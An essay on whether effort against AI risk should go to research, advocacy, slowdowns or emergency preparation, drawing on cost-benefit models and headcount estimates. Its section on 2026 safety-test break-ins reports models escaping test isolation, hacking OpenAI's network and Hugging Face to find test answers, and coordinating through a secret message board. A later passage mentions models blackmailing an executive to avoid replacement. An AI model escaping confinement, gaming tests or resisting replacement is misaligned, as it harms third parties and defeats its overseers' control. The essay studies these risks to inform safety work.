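An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described many kinds in a 2011 paper. Armstrong and colleagues, including Bostrom, apply the term to what teams know about their own and their rivals' abilities. The most obvious kind for AI is a finding that helps someone cause harm, such as a list of questions about biological weapons that get past a filter.

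A 1999 memo is good evidence that even a general warning can interest an attacker in a weapon. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his allies had noticed the potential of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But an attack requires more than interest, and as far as anyone knows, al-Qaeda never built a usable biological weapon. A general warning usually helps an attacker less than a working method would, and it may be enough to persuade a government to act.

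Safety research can also make AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss training models on people's preferences, which can look like a way to give AI human values. This training can make a model better behaved, but it can also make the model more useful for dangerous work, because users prefer smarter models. Efforts to make models truthful can have the same side effect unless they aim at honesty rather than knowledge.

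Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. They did this for anomaly detection (recognising unfamiliar inputs). More accurate image-recognition models tended to be better at it, but some methods improved detection without improving accuracy. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance AI to study its future dangers, since many neglected problems can be studied without more advanced systems. Some dangers are easier to study in very capable models, but researchers can often wait for others to build those.

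Warnings can attract investment too. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb, and the American government began the research that led to its own bomb. Einstein later regretted the letter. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail.

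Something similar may have happened with AI. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about extinction from AI, had interested many people in building artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one executive's recollection, in a post about a prominent critic, but it makes the effect hard to dismiss. Commercial interest might still have led to the same investment a few years later. Nobody knows whether the warnings did more to hasten dangerous AI or to improve preparations for it.

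### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, a safety test caused harm. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable model that the company used only internally.

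The agents do not seem to have been trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to help them pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents seemed more focused on how the test was scored than on stealing the answers. On either account, an attempt to do well on a test led to an attack on a company that had no part in the test.

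Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These cases are much stronger evidence of harm than the race models, because the harm actually happened. They also show why testing is hard to make safe. Testers often have to switch off a model's safeguards to learn the most it can do, which makes an escape more dangerous. The chief executive's good test was worth 5.45 to her. If an escape during the test would cause a loss of 100, a chance of escape above 5.45% would make the test not worth running.

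The break-in did reveal a danger, that OpenAI's agents could work together through a secret message board. Other companies could learn from this before more capable models did something worse. The break-in also led to pauses in some of OpenAI's work. But OpenAI could have learned much of the lesson without harming anyone else. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments.

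### When a partial result ends the search

The useless test in the release example did harm because the chief executive trusted it too much. An accurate test can also do harm, even if she interprets the result correctly, because she may then stop looking for risks.

Suppose a definitive study of her model would cost 8. With no other evidence, she would pay for it, because perfect information is worth 8.5 to her. Now suppose she gets the result of the good test for free. If the test does not flag the model, the probability of danger falls to 2.4%, and the study would save her only about 2. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to 47%, and the study would save her about 7.9. Both amounts are less than 8, so she cancels the study whatever the result.

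With only the test, she releases 20 of the 100 hazardous models in every 1,000, whereas with the study she would have held back all 100. Her expected loss, excluding the cost of research, rises from 1.5 to 4.55. Skipping the study is still a sensible choice for her because it saves the 8 that the study would have cost. But the people exposed to the 20 hazardous models bear the harm and get none of that saving.

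Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that advice from an AI system can worsen the decisions of people who then choose how much to investigate for themselves. They too judge the final decision without counting the cost of the investigation. In their model, an investigation costs more if it removes more uncertainty, whereas the chief executive's study has a fixed price. Under their assumption, advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are two possible states of the world, but it can when there are three.

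One example from Chen and colleagues is a doctor whose patient might benefit greatly from a treatment, benefit slightly, or be harmed by it. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have led to better decisions on average. They also show that, where advice can do this kind of harm, making it more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them.

Their proof is about AI advice, so it shows only that the same thing could happen with AI risk research. But the conditions are easy to imagine. A company may not know whether its model is safe, useful to terrorists, or likely to escape control. If a test shows that terrorists would gain little from the model, executives may be reassured and cancel a slower study of whether it would escape. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a related worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies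 to release models sooner. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

A company can protect itself by listing, before the first test, the questions it must answer before release. A good result on one question would then not be a reason to drop the others. The list also has to be short enough to finish, because people can use calls for more research to delay a precaution, as the tobacco companies did.

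### How researchers limit the harm

With staged disclosure, researchers first tell the people who can fix a weakness and publish later, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, reports weaknesses privately to the companies whose models it tests. However, outsiders cannot check evidence they haven't seen. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment to avoid speeding up its rivals, it also made the assessment harder to criticise. An independent evaluator who has seen everything can reduce this problem by stating publicly whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

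Selective sharing may help to prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the paper's model, such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, because both states do better by keeping it. When the rewards for winning are high, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

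The main protection for dangerous tests is isolation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes plans for tighter limits on network access, several layers of confinement, regular automated security tests, central control of incident response, and closer monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning. According to the report, the guardrails on OpenAI's products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, so an obvious precaution is to monitor models under test at least as closely as those the public can use. Isolation remains difficult to get right, since another OpenAI research model reached the internet through a network mistake only two months after the break-in.

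Independent reviewers can find problems that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to discuss. In an update to its first announcement of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its account of what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood later published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the review did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI could have acted on the warning signs. Reviewers would be better able to explain why a company missed such signs if they could choose which period to examine.

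## Should the next unit of effort go to research or to something else?

Even when research on AI risk is worthwhile, the next person or dollar may do more good in lobbying, slowing AI development or preparing for emergencies. The best choice depends on what other people are already doing. For example, the first team to test whether a model can help a novice grow a virus may change a company's plans, while the twentieth will probably confirm what the others found.

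A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of the effort on a problem brings about the same benefit. In that case:

value of one more person is proportional to: benefit of a doubling ÷ number of people already at work

If 200 people do research and 50 lobby, doubling the research would have to bring four times the benefit of doubling the lobbying for one more researcher to be worth as much as one more lobbyist. This rule is rough, and it fails in new fields, where the first few people may achieve little until they have worked out which questions to ask.

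### How much would be worth spending in total

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) calculated what society should pay to make extinction from AI less likely. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

In his main case, there is a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if nobody values future generations. By his formula, this would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

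Jones doesn't claim to know these inputs. He ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk could be anywhere from 0% to 2% and the other main inputs also varied widely. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. But in 33.1% of them the best amount was zero. Spending nothing is best when:

share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate × years until the danger × value of the removable risk (in years of GDP) < 1

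In the main case, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6, and society should keep its money.

The calculation is a strong argument that the world spends too little, provided that the money can buy safety. It doesn't show how a donor should divide the money, because Jones treats all spending as a single sum and assumes a level of effectiveness. A donor choosing between METR and a lobbying group needs to know how much each would lower the risk. The model also takes the development of AI as given, so it can't be used to evaluate a slowdown, whose main downside for society would be lost growth.

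The field could not soon absorb one per cent of American GDP, roughly $290 billion a year, because people who can do the work well are currently scarcer than money. According to the 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, only about 500 people worldwide work on the non-technical side of AI safety.

### The case for research in a young field

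In 2019 Rozendal and colleagues argued that the value of research follows an S-shaped curve as a field matures. Progress is slow at first because nobody has separated the important questions from the rest. It speeds up as each answer suggests several new questions, then slows again once people have answered the big questions or found that they can't. At that point the next person should move to more practical work.

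They placed the study of existential risk early on this curve. Experts disagreed about when AI might become dangerous and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, and different answers called for very different plans. Acting on a bad plan could also do lasting harm. Lobbying the wrong officials, or lobbying clumsily, might make governments less willing to take the subject seriously. A mistaken research paper is easier to correct, because several people usually have to act on it before it does damage.

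The essay also gives three conditions under which this advice would stop applying. If a danger is likely to arrive soon, acting on the best available guess may be better than building a careful strategy. If researchers already know enough but few people are willing to act, the money should go to lobbying. If other people are about to do something irreversible, someone may have to intervene before the analysis is finished. Those who now favour advocacy believe all three conditions have been met. So the two sides largely agree on how the value of research changes over time, but disagree about what stage the field has reached.

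One early reader of the essay suspected that researchers had already found most of the big considerations this kind of work could reveal, and invited Rozendal and colleagues to prove otherwise within a few years. If-then commitments are some evidence against that view, since AI companies began to adopt them only in 2023. But a handful of useful ideas in seven years doesn't show that another will come soon.

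Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued that research is also worth funding because it produces experts. Nobody can predict exactly what a government will ask during an emergency, but someone who has spent years on related problems may be able to answer in a day. On this view, a paper can be worth writing even if nobody reads it.

Even the head of CeSIA, who wants more advocacy, partly supports this argument. He credits a decade of building up the field for governments now having competent AI safety agencies. About 150 of the 400 people who attended training courses he founded have gone on to work in the field, including at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. However, these were courses, not research, and many of those people might have found such jobs anyway. Expertise also helps only if someone with power asks for it, so the argument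 is weaker for researchers whom no official has met.

### Three researchers for every advocate

The best-known estimate in this dispute is Jason Green-Lowe's from 2025, that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates were working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington.

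He counted them using organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages. He classed people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those who worked in communications or government relations as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out government employees, most professors, and everyone doing technical safety research.

Some of his choices were debatable, but changing them makes only a modest difference.

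| Way of counting | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add the ten staff of his own group as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Assume researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half an advocate's effectiveness | About 180 | About 65 | 2.8 |

A larger problem is that readers can't check how he classified anyone, because he withheld his list to protect people's privacy. The ratio can also look better supported than it is, because several people repeat it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses Green-Lowe's numbers, and so does Dickens, who surveyed possible AI projects for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. All of them rely on one person's count, which is now more than a year old.

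Some of the people arguing for advocacy also stand to gain from it. Most of the field's large donors had refused to fund Green-Lowe's group, and he expected his staff to need new jobs. The head of CeSIA says he has "skin in this game", since his think tank does the work he wants donors to support. Dickens had no such stake, but he had already chosen to look at advocacy when he began his detailed review, partly because he felt less able to judge technical research. He spent three months on the report and had no background in policy.

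Supporters of research have interests too. Rozendal and colleagues wrote their essay for Convergence, a new organisation that planned to do strategy research, and used it to explain why such an organisation should exist. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who would be paid the same whichever side is right.

### What the ratio implies

Green-Lowe argues that advocates should outnumber researchers, because the people doing the central job should outnumber those who support them. He compares advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but a team of five surveyors and one carpenter will build very few houses. He considers advocacy the central job because only governments can change AI companies' incentives.

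How many people should do each kind of work depends on how much that work improves the result. Dozens of investigators may prepare a criminal case that one lawyer presents in court, and swapping those numbers would make little sense.

Suppose political influence equals the quality of the proposals multiplied by the number of officials who hear a good case for them. One more advocate would increase the number of advocates by 1.8%, and one more researcher would increase the number of researchers by 0.5%. If the same percentage increase in either group raises influence equally, the advocate adds 3.6 times as much influence. But if doubling the researchers would improve the proposals so much that influence rises four times as much as it would from doubling the advocates, the researcher adds slightly more. Nobody has measured these effects, so the ratio is a reason to suspect that advocacy is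 neglected, but it doesn't prove it.

### Ignorance, incentives and silence

Green-Lowe argues, more fundamentally, that AI companies take risks because of their incentives. A company that releases a model early keeps the profits, while the public bears much of any harm. A law could change those incentives, but more papers won't. He ranks work by how many steps it is from such a change. Lobbying a legislator is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general theory is four. The more steps there are, the more people have to act before the work has any effect.

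Yet some of his best evidence is about ignorance. In December 2024 he met people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, an official in a congressman's local office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. These people did need information, but researchers already had it, so a conversation would have helped them more than a new study.

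*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar case about international institutions. In 2023 senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. It also reports that, of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance, about a third contained the word "cyber" and one contained "takeover".

A reader objected that this search was too narrow, and had an AI model look for the idea instead of the word. The model found 108 submissions (7%) that raised the possibility of losing control of AI. The author accepted the point but maintained that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or something comparable.

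This silence is hard to interpret because some organisations leave the subject out deliberately. The same author describes a joint submission by about ten groups, most of which had publicly supported "red lines" for AI. The submission named no specific danger because the groups feared that officials would stop reading if it did. Officials may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is wary of early regulation, reported after the AI summit in Delhi that global policy circles considered it impolite to talk about very powerful AI.

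Officials need more research if the finding that would inform their decision doesn't exist yet. If it exists but they haven't heard it, someone needs to tell them about it. An official who understands the danger but fears falling behind rivals or losing an election may need pressure from voters or an agreement with those rivals. The dispute between research and advocacy is partly about which kind of official is most common, and nobody has surveyed a representative group to find out.

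### Unfinished policies

Some critics reply that the advocates don't yet have good enough policies to promote. Ball fears that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules, and Richard Ngo has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can speed up the race.

The advocates answer that many sensible measures are ready to be adopted. In the United States, for example, no law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, although experts have recommended it for years. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has said that about 40 fairly easy steps would probably remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. He has also said that he has become far more pessimistic about whether companies will take them.

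Ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI suggest that both sides have a point. The best company's risk management scored 35% in 2024. A company that copied all its rivals' best practices would have scored 59%, so pressure on companies could bring large improvements without new ideas. But the remaining 41 points would require measures that no company had adopted, some of which may not exist yet. A point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk, so the last 41 could matter much more or much less than the first 59.

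Another reader of the CeSIA post pointed out that current tests may stop working on AI systems that keep learning after release. The author agreed, but thought that mandatory testing and incident reports would reveal the problem. This is a better argument for rules that produce evidence, like those Casper and colleagues propose, than for a law that would lock in today's tests for ten years.

### Does advocacy work?

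Some examples of lobbying are encouraging. A single employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded Canadian members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement about superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. About 40 members of the US Congress have now publicly discussed human-level AI or a loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But AI advanced enormously in those years, so many of them might have spoken up without any lobbying. The CeSIA author counts only about three of them who are willing to sacrifice something to push for safety.

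The best experiments on persuasion find small effects. In one well-known study, ten-minute doorstep conversations in which canvassers listened as well as talked shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from different people, and that donors should stop treating repetition as waste. That may be right, but the small effects also suggest that each additional conversation achieves little. Advocacy would then be worthwhile mainly where a few people make important decisions, or where a small shift could tip a close vote.

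Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens believes much of it already has, by drawing people into building AI, but that advocates can avoid this by stressing AI's danger instead of its importance. His review of research on protests found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support. He infers that milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to do harm, though he acknowledges he has no direct evidence. He also reports that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

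Research could settle some of this. A professional advocate who replied to the CeSIA post described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab that compared how descriptions of 11 possible harms from AI affected about 3,500 participants' willingness to act. People mentioned job losses first, but job losses were among the harms least likely to make them act. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. A campaign that knew this would choose different messages, so a month spent on the trial might help it more than another month of meetings.

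The CeSIA post itself recommends more research of this kind, along with better ways to measure political will and convincing demonstrations of danger. Its author, an advocate, shows policymakers one such demonstration, an Anthropic experiment in which AI models in a simulated company tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. He would still like the field to have at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

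### Slowing down to give research more time

A campaign to slow AI development competes with research for staff and money, but if it succeeds, it gives every researcher more time. Suppose 200 people are working on safeguards and a dangerous system will arrive in three years. A donor could pay for 50 more researchers, which would add 150 years of work. The same 50 people could instead campaign for a one-year delay, which would add 200 years of work if they won. To match the extra researchers, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a delay by 75 percentage points (150 ÷ 200), which would be very hard for 50 people to do.

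If 2,000 people were working on safeguards, a one-year delay would add 2,000 person-years of work, and the campaign would need to raise the chance by only 7.5 points. A slowdown is therefore worth more when there are more researchers to use it. The example leaves out other effects of a delay, such as the time it gives governments to prepare and the medicines that would arrive a year later. It also assumes the researchers can make progress with existing systems, but some may need the next generation of AI to study its problems.

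*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports estimates of the total effect by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies carry on much as they do now, with a few people at each trying to add safeguards, and at about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He later raised the 7% figure to about 19% and said that much would depend on how well governments carried out the plan. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. Under either estimate, much of the benefit comes from having time to apply technical safety work.

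A slowdown also needs research. Governments would have to detect forbidden training runs, decide what evidence should trigger a halt, and know when it was safe to continue. Dickens thinks a moratorium on the most advanced AI is the best way to prevent extinction, but he could not find a set of policies that would plausibly be enough. The closest he knew of was a paper by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The paper mainly lists questions that researchers would need to answer first.

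Political support is the other obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The evaluators would produce research, and companies can admit them without waiting for anyone else. Agreeing on a pace is much harder. A detailed slowdown plan that Greenblatt helped write depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029, and President Trump has said he does not want to slow down.

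People also disagree about whether a long delay would be worthwhile. Further tests of AI can't fully settle this, because it depends partly on values. Dickens argues that losing a few decades of medical progress would matter far less than extinction, if future generations count about as much as people alive today. Someone who gives future generations little weight may disagree. In earlier work that considered only people's own interests, Jones found that accepting quite a large risk of extinction could be worthwhile if AI would greatly reduce deaths from other causes.

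### Leaving questions to future AI systems

Some researchers want to postpone much of today's strategy work because AI may soon be able to do it. They guess that in about five years, though possibly in as few as 1.5 or as many as 15, the world will be able to do a hundred times as much strategy research as it can now. Today's discoveries about later problems would then be a tiny part of the total. These researchers would concentrate on decisions that people have to make before then, such as how to stop early AI systems from concentrating power in a few hands. They would postpone most work on how to divide up the resources of space or write laws for living alongside superintelligent machines, but still do a little of it in case AI never becomes able to take it over.

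One reply accepts the reasoning but finds the effect smaller than it looks, because the help is uncertain. By the rule of thumb about doublings, work done now is worth a hundredth as much if a hundred times more work will follow. If p is the probability of that extra work:

value of working now = full value × [(1 − p) + p ÷ 100]

Work done now on a topic keeps about half its value if there is a 50% chance that AI will help with that topic later, and about 11% if the chance is 90%. One project can easily be more than twice as good as another, so a 50% chance of help from AI would often not change which project is best. A topic with a 90% chance of such help should still receive about a tenth as much effort as an equally important topic with no chance of it.

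Those who would postpone the work answered that a probability above 90% is reasonable for some questions. For example, people living before the industrial revolution could have predicted quite safely that, before anyone reached the Moon, others would have far more capacity to plan for space travel. Those in favor of postponing also thought the formula should account for how much difference a researcher could make if the help never arrives, since that is the main case in which work done now matters. This might happen if one company kept its best systems to itself, for instance. They were unsure whether an outsider's work would then count for a lot or for very little.

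How much of the research AI can take over also depends on the kind of question. Strategy questions rarely have benchmarks like the ones that guided the AI agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. If people can't tell good strategic advice from bad, a hundred times as much of it may not help them. They may need to work on ways to check AI's research before they rely on it.

Some preparations take a fixed amount of time, no matter how good the planning is. A network to detect new pathogens needs laboratories and trained staff, and a political coalition needs people who trust one another. The head of CeSIA expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up agreement among people, which would make advocacy more valuable as AI improves. This is plausible, but it assumes AI will remain a poor substitute for human persuasion and negotiation.

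### Conditions that favour each use of effort

The choice is easier for a specific danger than for the field as a whole.

| Use of the next person or dollar | When it is likely to be the best choice |
|---|---|
| Research on the danger | A decision is close, a study could finish in time, and the person deciding would act on the result |
| Research on safeguards | People agree that the danger is serious, but no existing measure is good enough |
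| Advocacy | A good measure exists, and those who could require it haven't heard the case or have little reason to act |
| A slowdown | Safeguards need more time than they are likely to get, the main rivals would comply, and many researchers could use the delay |
| Emergency preparation | Prevention may fail, people could recover, and the same measure would help against several dangers |
| Leaving the question to AI | The decision is years away, people could check the answer, and nothing has to be built first |

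By these conditions, the next dollar for DNA screening should probably go to advocacy, because people already know how to screen and the law doesn't require it. Another laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices is a good use of research money, since the last one was inconclusive and used models that are now outdated. Governments would need better ways of detecting secret training runs to enforce a halt, so people who campaign for a halt have good reason to pay for research as well.

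A donor with $10 million can spread it across several of these options and move money as conditions change. One person usually has to choose, and her own abilities may matter more than what the field needs on average. Green-Lowe thinks many researchers could learn to lobby within months, and some surely could. But even if the average advocate is worth 3.6 average researchers, a virologist who is five times as productive as her colleagues and would be only an average advocate should stay in research.
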